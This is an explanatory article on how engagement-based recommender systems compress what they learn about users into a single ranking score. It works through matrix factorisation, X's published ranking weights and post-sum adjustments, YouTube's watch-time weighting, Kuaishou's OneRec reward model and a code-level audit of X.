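# Recommender systems that rank by engagement: how they reduce what they learn about users to one score, and what follows

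## How a recommender reduces what it has learned about a user to one score

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person, such as films, products, songs, news stories, short videos or friends' posts, from a collection too large for anyone to look through. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon ran the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s. Recommenders now choose nearly everything people watch on TikTok and much of what they see on YouTube, Instagram and Facebook.

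Most of these systems record what people do and use the records to learn an *embedding*, a list of numbers, for each person and each item. They use the embeddings and other data to predict what a person would do if shown an item. They then turn the predictions into a single number per item, the *ranking score*, and sort the items by it. The model and formula that produce the score are together called the *ranker*. A system may describe a person with hundreds of numbers, but these affect the order of her feed only through each item's score.

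Most platforms predict *engagement*, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A company may care more about revenue, or about whether users are content and come back next month, but those outcomes, unlike clicks, give no usable feedback about one post shown to one person at one moment. Narayanan gives this as the reason that engagement became the core of the ranker. He describes engagement as a *proxy* for the larger goals, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters and can diverge from it. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised ones, were soon everywhere, and the company switched to expected viewing time, which is also a proxy.

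In economics, a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from her behaviour, such as that she wanted to watch a video because she watched it to the end. A *stated preference* is what she says she wants when asked. The two conflict when someone watches clips until two in the morning but says in a survey that she would like to see fewer of them. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders often treat recorded actions as revealed preferences, although many of these actions are fast reactions that people might not endorse on reflection. She proposes surveys as one way to learn what people prefer on reflection. Her paper offers a framework and a research agenda but no new measurements. Stated preferences are not necessarily more accurate than revealed ones, because people misremember and sometimes describe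 the person they would like to be.

### Learning embeddings from ratings

The idea of describing people and items by learned numbers became famous through a contest. In 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 anonymous customers had given to more than 17,000 films, on a scale of one to five stars. It offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions for about 3 million withheld ratings beat the company's own by 10 percent. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Its own system scored 0.9514, so a winner needed 0.8563 or lower.

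In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explained matrix factorisation, which all the top contestants, including the eventual winner, were using by the end of the contest. Their team had won the 2007 progress prize with an improvement of 8.43 percent and, after joining with another team, the 2008 prize with 9.46 percent.

The ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. At Netflix's figures that table has roughly 8.5 billion cells, and only a little over 1 percent of them hold a rating. The task is to guess the rest. Older methods looked for "neighbours", customers who had rated the same films alike. Matrix factorisation instead gives every customer *u* a list of numbers *p*ᵤ and every film *i* a list *q*ᵢ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. Each number in the film's list measures how much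 of some quality the film has, and it may be negative. The matching number in the customer's list measures how much that customer likes the quality. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up:

predicted rating = *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ

Nobody fills in these lists by hand. The system searches for the numbers that make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all the ratings it has:

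(actual rating − *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ)² + λ(‖*q*ᵢ‖² + ‖*p*ᵤ‖²)

The left-hand term is the squared error. The right-hand term, called regularisation, penalises large numbers in either list. Without it, the system could fit the known ratings very closely, including their random variation, and then predict new ratings badly. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and engineers usually choose it by checking predictions against ratings left out of training.

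A common search method goes through the ratings one at a time. If the current lists give a prediction of 3.2 for a film that a customer rated 4, the error is 0.8. The algorithm adds a small multiple of the customer's numbers to the film's, and of the film's numbers to the customer's, with both multiples proportional to the error. It also shrinks the numbers in both lists slightly because of the penalty, then moves to the next rating. After many passes through the ratings, the numbers stop changing much.

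Much of the variation in ratings is unrelated to personal taste, so Koren and colleagues model it separately. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a customer called Joe is a harsh critic who gives 0.3 less than average. The estimate for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 before his tastes are considered. The embeddings are used only to model the variation that remains.

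Learned dimensions rarely have names, and the system doesn't need names to predict. When the same researchers plotted films by the two most important dimensions in the Netflix data, they could recognise something in both. One ran from lowbrow comedy and horror for a male or adolescent audience to serious drama with strong female leads, the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. But *Annie Hall* landed next to *Citizen Kane*, and it took a third dimension to separate them. Less important dimensions are harder to name, and the researchers allow for "completely uninterpretable dimensions". Rotating all the embeddings together around the origin changes no dot product or length, and so doesn't change the quantity that the system minimises. Nothing in the basic method therefore favours axes that match human words.

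Star ratings are deliberate judgements, but most platforms have few of them and a great deal of data on behaviour. The same method works with a table that records what each user bought, watched or clicked instead of how they rated it. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) points out that the system then has no direct input from users about their preferences, and in particular little evidence of what they dislike. A person who did not watch a programme may have hated the idea of it or never heard of it. One partial remedy is to attach a degree of confidence to each observation, so that a show somebody watches every week counts for more than one they had on once.

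### From a billion posts to a sorted list

Netflix had about 18,000 titles at the time of the contest, but Instagram's Explore page draws on billions of posts, too many for any company to run its best model on each one every time somebody opens the app. Large systems therefore work in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) already called the division into candidate generation and ranking classic, and Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a version with more stages.

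Retrieval comes first and only has to find plausible candidates. A common design uses two neural networks, or "towers", one to turn the platform's data on a user into a user embedding and the other to turn its data on an item into an item embedding. Training adjusts both towers so that users lie close to the items they engaged with. The match between a user and an item is usually the dot product again, as defined in *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026). This design is fast because the item tower doesn't use data about the user, so the platform can compute all the item embeddings in advance and then quickly search for those nearest to the user. But keeping the towers separate means the model cannot use data about the pair, such as how often this user has liked this author's posts, which Meta notes is usually the most powerful kind.

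At Instagram a light ranking model then cuts thousands of candidates down to about a hundred. It is trained to predict which items the heavier model after it would rank highest. The heavy model does use data about the user-item pair, and it predicts several actions at once. It builds one internal list of numbers for the user and item together. Separate output layers then use that list to compute one *action probability* each, the predicted chance that this user clicks, likes, comments, or asks to see less. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the general pattern for models that predict several outcomes. Some rankers predict fewer. *DRanker* (2026), a model for the Disney+ homepage, predicts only whether a viewer will engage with a title and for how long. Its developers tried ranking on the first prediction alone and on both.

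These predictions are rough. By Narayanan's figures, users engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. He says this is because people are hard to predict. Over millions of users, the predictions are still accurate enough to be useful.

A list of probabilities cannot be sorted until somebody decides how they trade off. The usual device is a *weighted sum*: multiply each probability by a chosen weight and add up the results. Meta describes one for Explore, in which a likely click or like raises an item's score and a likely request to see less lowers it. Write *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ for the chances of those three actions and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for their weights, and the formula begins:

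score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ − *w*₃*a*₃ + …

The numbers in this example are invented, and larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic easy. A click has a weight of 1, a like 5 and a "see less" −10. A celebrity video has a 30 percent chance of a click, 2 percent of a like and 2 percent of a "see less", so it scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20. A friend's holiday photograph has a 10 percent chance of a click, 4 percent of a like and 1 percent of a "see less", so it scores the same: 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. If an engineer raises the weight of a like to 10, the photograph scores 0.40 and the video 0.30, so the photograph ranks higher even though no prediction about the user has changed.

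Companies across the industry use versions of this formula. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, write that Pinterest's system "requires an aggregated score" to rank, and that each action gets a weight according to business need. In *Hybrid GPU-CPU Retrieval for Personalized Search at Ultra-Large Scale* (2026), the weights balance relevance against engagement and can differ between segments of traffic. X, then Twitter, published its weights in 2023. Instagram (2020) described a product instead of a sum, multiplying the probability of a like, raised to one power, by the probability that the user does not tap "not interested", raised to another. This differs less from a weighted sum than it appears to, because taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of logarithms without changing the ranking.

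The final score has no natural unit and is useful for little besides ranking items against each other. In a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan warned that doubling a post's score under X's formula does not necessarily double the number of people it reaches.

### Two items, one score

A small example shows what the dot product does to the information in an embedding. Suppose a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1, 0.6), and pretend its dimensions are named cooking, celebrity quarrels and local news. She cares a lot about cooking, very little about celebrity quarrels, and moderately about local news. Item A, a cooking video, is (1, 0, 0). Item B, a story about a celebrity quarrel in her town, is (0, 3, 1).

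| Dimension | User | Item A | Added to A's score | Item B | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Celebrity quarrels | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Local news | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | **0.9** | | **0.9** |

Both items score 0.9. Item A matches her strongest interest, while item B combines a moderate interest with a large amount of something she barely cares about. The totals don't preserve this difference, so the sort treats the items as equals. Many other items would tie with them, including (0, 9, 0), which contains only celebrity quarrel, but enough of it to offset her near-indifference.

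The system still stores the embeddings, so an engineer could recover the breakdown in the table. But with real embeddings, she would find that the score came largely from, say, dimension 47, and nobody would know what that dimension represents.

### Three places where information drops out

A recommender loses information about the user during training, again when it makes a prediction, and again when it combines predictions into one score. Fixing the problem at one of these points does not fix it at the other two.

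Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Training compresses these records into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, keeping only what helps to predict the recorded behaviour. Suppose the user in the example wishes she read more about science. If the wish never changes what she taps, storing it in her embedding would not reduce the prediction error, and regularisation would push any number that encoded only the wish towards zero. The embedding may also hold things she never disclosed. Some years ago Black customers complained that Netflix showed them thumbnails featuring minor Black characters, and the company answered that it does not ask about race. Both can be true, because viewing history correlates with race closely enough for an algorithm to reconstruct something like the category without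 anyone intending it.

Some of this loss is deliberate and useful, since a model that kept every chance detail of past data would predict the future less accurately. How much to keep has to be tested. On the Netflix data, accuracy kept improving as Koren and colleagues lengthened their embeddings, up to 1,500 numbers in the most elaborate version. But they measured accuracy against recorded ratings, and longer embeddings cannot recover a user's wish if nothing in the data reflects it.

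Prediction reduces what is left to one number per action. The example showed this for a dot product. The output layer of a neural network is more flexible, but it also turns a long internal list into a single probability, and many different lists lead to the same probability. The flexibility does help. In *SilverTorch* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), engineers at Meta complain that the dot product "oversimplifies user-item interactions". They re-scored the retrieved items with a neural network that compares embeddings in a richer way. For one major type of engagement, the share of the relevant items that appeared among the top 100 rose from 20.3 to 24.2 percent. For a measure of consumption, it rose only from 25.3 to 25.7 percent. The test also changed the formula for combining predictions, so it does not isolate how much of the loss comes from the dot product, but it does suggest that the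 loss is larger for some actions than for others.

The celebrity video and the holiday photograph differed in every prediction but had the same total score once the predictions were combined. The weights determine how much each prediction counts in that total. If a like adds 5 points and a "see less" subtracts 10, one "see less" cancels two likes. Data about users cannot determine the weights until someone decides what the weights are meant to achieve. Meta describes an automatic search for good settings, but its engineers first choose which metric to improve and how far other metrics may fall. A company's priorities enter most openly when it sets the weights. They also enter earlier and less visibly, when it chooses which actions to predict, because an outcome that nobody predicts has a weight of zero.

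Separating these losses is useful because they need different fixes. Changing the weights cannot recover a user's lost wish to read about science, and a better embedding does not help if the formula rewards the wrong action. A survey question that feeds a new prediction could help with the first problem, but somebody would still have to choose a weight for that prediction.

### Scoring items as if each stood alone

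All the rankers described so far score each item without regard to the others on the screen, which engineers call pointwise scoring. *H2CE* (2026), a paper on search for restaurants and other places, points out that a pointwise ranker can separate relevant places from irrelevant ones but has no explicit means of comparing three branches of the same chain with each other. Adding up separate scores also cannot capture how one item changes the value of another. The second of two near-identical videos is worth less to someone who has just watched the first, while a recipe and a guide to its one unusual ingredient may be worth more together than apart.

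Suppose the candidates for the user with the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) include twenty cooking videos at (1, 0, 0) and twenty local news reports at (0, 0, 1). Every cooking video scores 0.9 and every news report 0.6. Sorting by score puts all twenty cooking videos first, rather than mixing the two in the three-to-two ratio of her interests. Although every prediction was correct, she will see no local news if she stops scrolling after fifteen items. The system will then record no engagement with local news, which is poor evidence for the next round of training because she never saw any.

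Narayanan describes the same effect with people in place of topics. Under the naive method, a user who engages with one poster would get a feed dominated by that poster. He adds that variety also guards against wrong predictions, since no algorithm can predict with certainty what a person wants at a given moment. Platforms therefore add *re-ranking*, a step that changes the order of items after the ranker has scored them. Meta's example is a rule against showing items by the same author in sequence. Meta also uses this step to remove or push down potentially harmful posts.

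Such rules can lower engagement. Jiang and colleagues report that past experiments at Pinterest that deliberately raised diversity lowered clicks and saves by more than 1 percent. That is a real loss by the company's measure, but it is weak evidence about whether users were worse off, because clicks and saves are the proxies the ranker was already maximising, and almost any change to its order should lower them, at least in the short run.

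More recent work tries to model the interaction between items in a list. *UniRank* (2026) builds a list by repeatedly filling the position about which the model is most confident, taking into account the items on both sides. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses a model that reads the complete list in the order the user would see it and scores it as a whole. To test whether the model responds to repetition, its developers replaced items in a list with others from the same category and observed how the score changed. They caution that a replacement may also be less relevant to the user, so the test cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of lower relevance. Such models address the problem of recommending the three branches of the same chain. They still produce a single score, now for a list rather than an item, and that score can still be a prediction of clicks.

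### A list needs an order

The main reply to complaints about the single score is that a phone shows posts one above the other, so they must be put in some order. Any complete order of a finite set of items amounts to a score, because the last item can be given 1, the next to last 2, and so on. A *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest on top, uses the time of posting as its score and discards even more information about the reader than an engagement ranker does. A newspaper editor laying out a front page also reduces many considerations to an order, without writing down any numbers.

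This reply is correct, and it shows that having a score is not a fault in itself. It also makes a practical point that is harder to answer. A ranker needs an input it can get for every item within a fraction of a second. Platforms have enormous numbers of engagement records, but they have considered judgements from very few people about very few posts. Anyone who proposes a different score has to say where its inputs will come from.

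The need to put a list in order does not justify the particular scores that platforms use. It does not imply that predicted clicks should decide the order, that the company rather than the user should set the weights, or that each item's score should ignore the items around it. The video and the photograph tied when a like was worth 5 points, and the photograph won when a like was worth 10. Both settings produce a sorted list, so the need for one is no reason to prefer either setting.

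## What published code and engineering papers show

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes code from its recommender, and in 2023 it became the first to publish the weights in its ranking formula. Outsiders know Facebook's 2018 weights from internal company documents. Each of X's releases omitted something important, but together they show in unusual detail how one company combines dozens of predictions into a score.

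### X's formula from 2023 to 2026

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code did not include the weights for each type of engagement. Engineers change these often and store them apart from the code, as Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute, so Twitter had to publish them separately. It soon replaced the file. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's engineers said the first set was left over from the years under Jack Dorsey. The replacement weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 13.5, a reply that drew engagement from the post's author at 75, and a report to the moderators at −369.

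Commentators have sometimes misreported these numbers. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) both say a reply was worth 27 reposts. A reply was worth 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes (13.5 ÷ 0.5).

X published the code for a new system in January 2026. Musk had promised it on 10 January, along with a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The new ranker is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. X left out the weights that set how much a reply counts relative to a like, which it had published in 2023. It withheld them "for security reasons", according to Engadget.

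In the notes to the next large update, dated 15 May, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that the transformer, called Phoenix, predicts from a user's history of likes, replies and shares. They include replying, quoting, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. A separate component then combines the predicted probabilities in a weighted sum. X also says in the notes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature, so its engineers no longer choose which facts about a post the model considers, though they still choose the weights. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, had assumed from the January code that the hand-tuned sum was gone, but found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions.

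X finally released the values on 13 August 2026, in a new version of the code. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, described this version as roughly 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. Antipov (2026) lists the main weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. His figures match those that Social Media Today relayed, in rounded form, from Business Insider. They also match those in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose writer used AI to read the repository. An academic paper, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), confirms that X kept the additive formula and cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. The weight for viewing time is less certain because only the blog post gives it.

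| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | – | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | – | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback short of a report) | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | as above | −58.8 |
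| Blocking the author | as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 |

A dash means that these sources give no weight for that action. The August formula has about sixty terms, many with small weights, such as 0.4 for a click on the post, 0.2 for a click on an outside link, and 0.05 for opening a photograph or video.

In 2023 Narayanan noticed that Twitter did not seem to predict how long a user would pause on a post. He welcomed this, arguing that rewarding such involuntary behaviour spreads trashy content that people cannot help staring at but would never repost. By August 2026 the formula included viewing time, shown in the last row of the table. Its weight is only 0.004, but it multiplies a number of seconds, whereas the other weights multiply probabilities that are usually far below 1. Thirty expected seconds add 0.12 to the score, as much as a 24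 percent chance of a like.

### Two posts under the August weights

The probabilities in this example are invented. Post A is a photograph of a restored steam engine, and the user is fairly likely to like it. Post B is a sneering remark about cyclists, which she probably won't like but may well reply to.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: added to score | B: probability | B: added to score |
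|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | **0.095** | | **0.137** |

Post B ranks higher even though its probability of a like is a fifth of A's. Nearly all of B's score comes from a 3 percent chance of a reply. The one-in-10,000 risk of a report lowers its score, and a risk of about one in 3,600 (0.00028) would be enough to make the two posts tie. If the user were likely to look at A's photograph for eleven seconds longer than at B's remark, A would gain 0.044 on B and pass it, assuming that the formula applies the published weight directly to seconds.

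Under the 2023 weights, with no credit for the copied link, B would have won more easily, by 0.378 to 0.118. The scores have no natural unit, so a better comparison is how likely a reply to B has to be before B overtakes A. With everything else in the example fixed, that probability is about 1.1 percent under the 2023 weights and about 2.2 percent under the August weights. Cutting the weight of a reply made it harder for a provocative post to win through replies alone.

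The formula has one weight for replies, whether they are thanks or abuse. In August 2026, while disputing a study of the feed, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to users' seeing ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it (quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). X responded by raising the reward for predicted replies to friends, without making the model distinguish angry replies from friendly ones. Bier called this a 15-fold boost. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, however, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other, which makes the weight 20, or four times its normal value.

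The boost would reverse the result of the example if the photograph came from such a friend and the remark from somebody else. A's 0.5 percent chance of a reply would then add 0.10 instead of 0.025, for a total of 0.17. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but the figure is his own, and Engadget's reporter wrote that their feed suggested otherwise. The code doesn't show how much less anger users saw. It supports only the narrower claim that X now gives more weight to a likely reply to a friend than to a likely reply to a stranger.

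### Predictions about one viewer, not counts of past actions

After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct them. The formula uses the probability that the particular person about to see the post will like or report it, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. Ten thousand likes from other people add nothing directly to the score, and a post nobody has seen yet can score high.

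Similar misunderstandings appeared before August. In Narayanan's account of the 2023 formula, the weights already multiply predicted probabilities. The 2026 update changed the model that makes the predictions. But Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the 2023 system had scored posts by how often people had actually liked, shared or answered them, and that only the new system used predictions.

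Predictions of engagement work better than counts for ranking posts. A post's like count is the same for every viewer, but a railway enthusiast is more likely to like a post about trains than someone who mutes the word "locomotive". A new post also has few likes to count. Counts favor posts that have already had a large audience, though predictions can do this to some extent too if the model learns from popularity.

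According to X's comment, the negative weight is large because reports are rare. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less probable than a like. If the average probability of a like is 2 percent, the average probability of a report is below 0.002 percent. The like then adds 0.01 to a typical post's score, and the report, with its weight of −234, subtracts less than 0.005. With a weight of −0.5, the risk of a report would have almost no effect on the order of posts.

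The number 468 is still meaningful if the predictions are accurate on average, because the weighted sum is then the expected value of a weighted count of the viewer's next actions. Over many viewings, sorting by this sum allows one additional report if it comes with more than 468 additional expected likes. Because reports are rare, a weight of −0.5 would be useless, but their rarity doesn't determine whether the weight should be −100, −234 or −1,000. X had to decide how many likes to give up to avoid one report.

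Past behaviour still affects the score because the model learns from it. According to Antipov, X's comments state that a negative reaction mainly changes recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a private chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on this part of the system. The blog post's conclusion is more cautious, because coordinated reports could still affect moderation or safety systems outside the formula. Counts may also matter elsewhere, since X's notes for May list engagement counts among the data that the system attaches to each candidate post.

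### What X does after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces five adjustments that X makes to the weighted sum. The first applies to posts whose predicted negatives outweigh their positives. X compresses their scores into a narrow band just above zero and keeps them in the same order. Without this step, a later discount of 25 percent would move a bad post up by changing its score from −0.20 to −0.15.

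X then looks for a post to try out from a little-known author. The author must have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views; Antipov adds an age limit of 24 hours. The system can move one such post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. Without a step like this, a post with a low predicted score might never get the responses that would show the prediction was wrong.

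Repeated authors lose part of their score. An author's highest-ranked post keeps all of it, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent and the fourth about 34 percent, with a floor of 25 percent. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where *k* is the number of posts by the same author already ranked above this one. In the example, post B scored about 0.137. If it were its author's second post in the ranking, its score would fall to 0.085, below the photograph's 0.095.

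X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow by 0.75. This discount alone would lower B's score to 0.102, still just above that of a photograph from a followed account. The same discount applies to replies and reposts by followed accounts, but not to their original posts. X also has an optional multiplier of 0.00001 for new users, which would leave them with little besides posts from the accounts they follow, but it is off by default.

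The fifth adjustment is for variety. X uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical method for choosing sets whose members have high scores and differ from each other. For two posts with equal scores, the value of the pair is proportional to 1 − *s*², where *s* is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, so unrelated posts get the full value and near-copies get almost none. A setting, currently 0.65, controls how far X favours score over variety. Antipov describes the step as rearranging posts so that neighbours resemble each other less. The blog's writer found that X then re-sorts the chosen posts by their original scores. If so, the method mainly affects which posts are chosen, and two similar posts may still appear side by side.

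X needs these repairs partly because its ranker, Phoenix, scores each candidate post using the viewer's history but without access to the other candidates, so X handles repetition afterwards with rules. X says it chose this pointwise scoring so that a post's score doesn't depend on which others are in the same batch, which lets it store the score and reuse it. According to the blog post, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which is why refreshing the page quickly can bring back much the same feed.

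Those rules qualify the company's claim that the transformer does "all the heavy lifting". The model learned the probabilities from data, but people at X chose 0.75 for strangers' posts, 0.5 for the decay, 1,000 followers as the limit for a small author, and 0.65 for variety. They also wrote rules about which posts the system may show. By the blog writer's count, 26 of those rules don't apply when the user follows the author. A broad spam filter can therefore keep a post out of strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it. In the last reordering, the system may move posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable content, which has nothing to do with the reader's interests.

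### YouTube's change from watch time to several predictions

YouTube has published its methods but not its weights. Its engineering papers are older than X's transformer, and their value is now historical, because they show how the company changed what it wanted to predict.

The 2016 paper by Covington, Adams and Sargin explains how YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time. The engineers started from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes or a no, in this case whether a user would click on a video shown to her. The method estimates odds, the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. They changed it by giving each clicked example in the training data a weight equal to the time that the user then watched, while each unclicked example kept a weight of 1. If the system showed videos *N* times and users clicked *k* times, the odds that the model learns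 are no longer *k*/(*N* − *k*) but

(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*)

where *T*ᵢ is the watch time after the *i*-th click. When clicks are rare, *N* − *k* is close to *N*, so the result is close to the average watch time for each showing of a video.

In a hypothetical example, YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. The first has a lurid thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 20 seconds on average. The second gets 40 clicks, and viewers stay for 300 seconds on average. A ranker based on clicks puts the first video higher, since its click rate is 10 percent and the second's is 4 percent. The weighted method divides total seconds watched by the number of showings without a click, so the first scores 2,000/900, or about 2.2, and the second 12,000/960, or 12.5. These scores are close to the true averages of 2 and 12 seconds per showing. Weighting by watch time removed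 much of the reward for a misleading thumbnail, but a video could still rank high by keeping people watching something they later regretted.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., Google, 2019) describes a ranker with two groups of predictions. The engagement predictions cover clicks and time spent watching, and the satisfaction predictions cover likes and the ratings users gave to recommendations. The satisfaction predictions brought back users' deliberate judgements, some of which users gave in answer to a direct question.

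When one network makes several predictions, what helps it predict a click may make it worse at predicting a good rating. Zhao and colleagues gave the model several small sub-networks, called experts, and a separate "gate" for each prediction. The gate determines how much that prediction draws on each expert. In live tests, this model did better on both engagement and satisfaction measures than a network in which all the predictions shared the same layers.

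YouTube's engineers combined the predictions by multiplying them together, with weights they tuned by hand to balance engagement and satisfaction. As with Instagram's formula, taking logarithms would turn this product into a weighted sum. YouTube did not publish the weights, so readers know that satisfaction counted but can't tell whether it often changed which video came first.

The same paper dealt with a flaw in clicks as evidence of what people want. Users click on the top item partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on those clicks will overrate whatever the previous model ranked first and rank it first again. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that received an item's position during training and learned how much of the clicking was due to position. The system left position out when ranking new videos. A click can also come from a misleading title or from habit,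 and the side network can't separate those from interest because it receives only the item's position.

### OneRec and the single reward

Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have described a system called OneRec in a series of papers since 2025. It generates recommendations instead of scoring a list of candidates. Each video is identified by a few code numbers, and videos with similar content share some of them. The model takes a user's history as input and produces the codes for the next video one at a time, much as a language model produces words. One network replaces the separate stages of retrieval and ranking.

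A recommendation model trained only to imitate past viewing would reproduce whatever the old recommender had shown people. In *OneRec* (2025), Deng and colleagues therefore needed a single measure of which outputs were better, so they trained a separate reward model on users' behaviour, including watch time and likes. The recommendation model generated many possible lists for a user, and the reward model scored them. The engineers then trained the recommendation model to make the highest-scoring list more probable and the lowest-scoring list less probable.

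The *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual weighted sum of predicted actions is difficult to tune by hand, treats all users alike and sets the goals against each other. It replaces the fixed weights with a neural network that has a separate branch to predict each action. The final part of the network combines the internal results of those branches with data on the user and the video to produce one number, called the P-score. The trade-offs can therefore differ between users. For example, a comment might count for much more with someone who rarely comments than with someone who comments on everything.

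The generator then learns from the P-score by comparing videos within a group produced for one user. Suppose a group of four receives scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.35, so training makes the fourth video more probable and the other three less probable. The update carries no information about why the fourth scored well, so it would be the same whether the reason was a high chance of a like or a long expected watch time. X combines its goals each time it ranks a post, whereas OneRec combines them during training, and the result becomes part of the generator's parameters.

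Kuaishou's OneRec still depends on human choices. Somebody selected the actions that its P-score network learns from and decided how errors on each of them count. The engineers also added other rewards by hand, including one for valid identifiers and one for business needs, such as showing fewer videos from accounts that mass-produce viral clips. An outsider can look up X's formula and see that a reply has ten times the weight of a like, but OneRec has no corresponding pair of numbers. The balance may also differ for every user, so an auditor would have to work it out by testing the reward model on many examples.

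*OneRec-V2* (2025) draws more of the reward directly from users' behaviour. Raw watch time favours long videos, since half of a ten-minute video is longer than all of a one-minute one. The new reward therefore compares the time a user spent on a video with their own record for videos of similar length. It counts roughly the top quarter as successes and an explicit dislike as a failure. This measures unusual interest better than raw watch time does, but it is still almost entirely a measure of engagement.

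Kuaishou also judged the results mainly by engagement. In live tests, the system described in the technical report raised the time people spent in the company's two apps by 0.54 and 1.24 percent, and OneRec-V2 raised it by 0.467 and 0.741 percent. Those are substantial gains for an app of that size. They are evidence that optimizing for the reward increased engagement, but they don't show whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

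### What outsiders still cannot see

Few researchers have audited a recommender by reading its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code, and that study concerned news apps. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's older repository, about 615,000 lines, as it stood after a large update in 2025, so their findings don't describe the August 2026 code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, stopping when they reached its origin in the repository or a dependency outside it.

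They sorted what they found into four classes. In the most open class, both the logic and the numbers are public, as with the formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, the logic is public but the company can set the numbers elsewhere. The discount for unfollowed accounts, for example, had a default of 0.75 in the code, which the live system could override. In the third, outsiders can see that the code calls a service but have no access to the service, as with the labels that Grok attached to posts. In the fourth, outsiders can see only a name, such as that of an internal table of "evergreen" content.

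The parts that decided which posts X removed and how it ranked the rest fell into the two most closed classes. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 points at which the running system depended on something absent from the release. They also found 36 references to settings in code from 2023 that the system no longer used. A reader who did not check whether that code was still in use could have spent a long time explaining a mechanism that no longer affected users.

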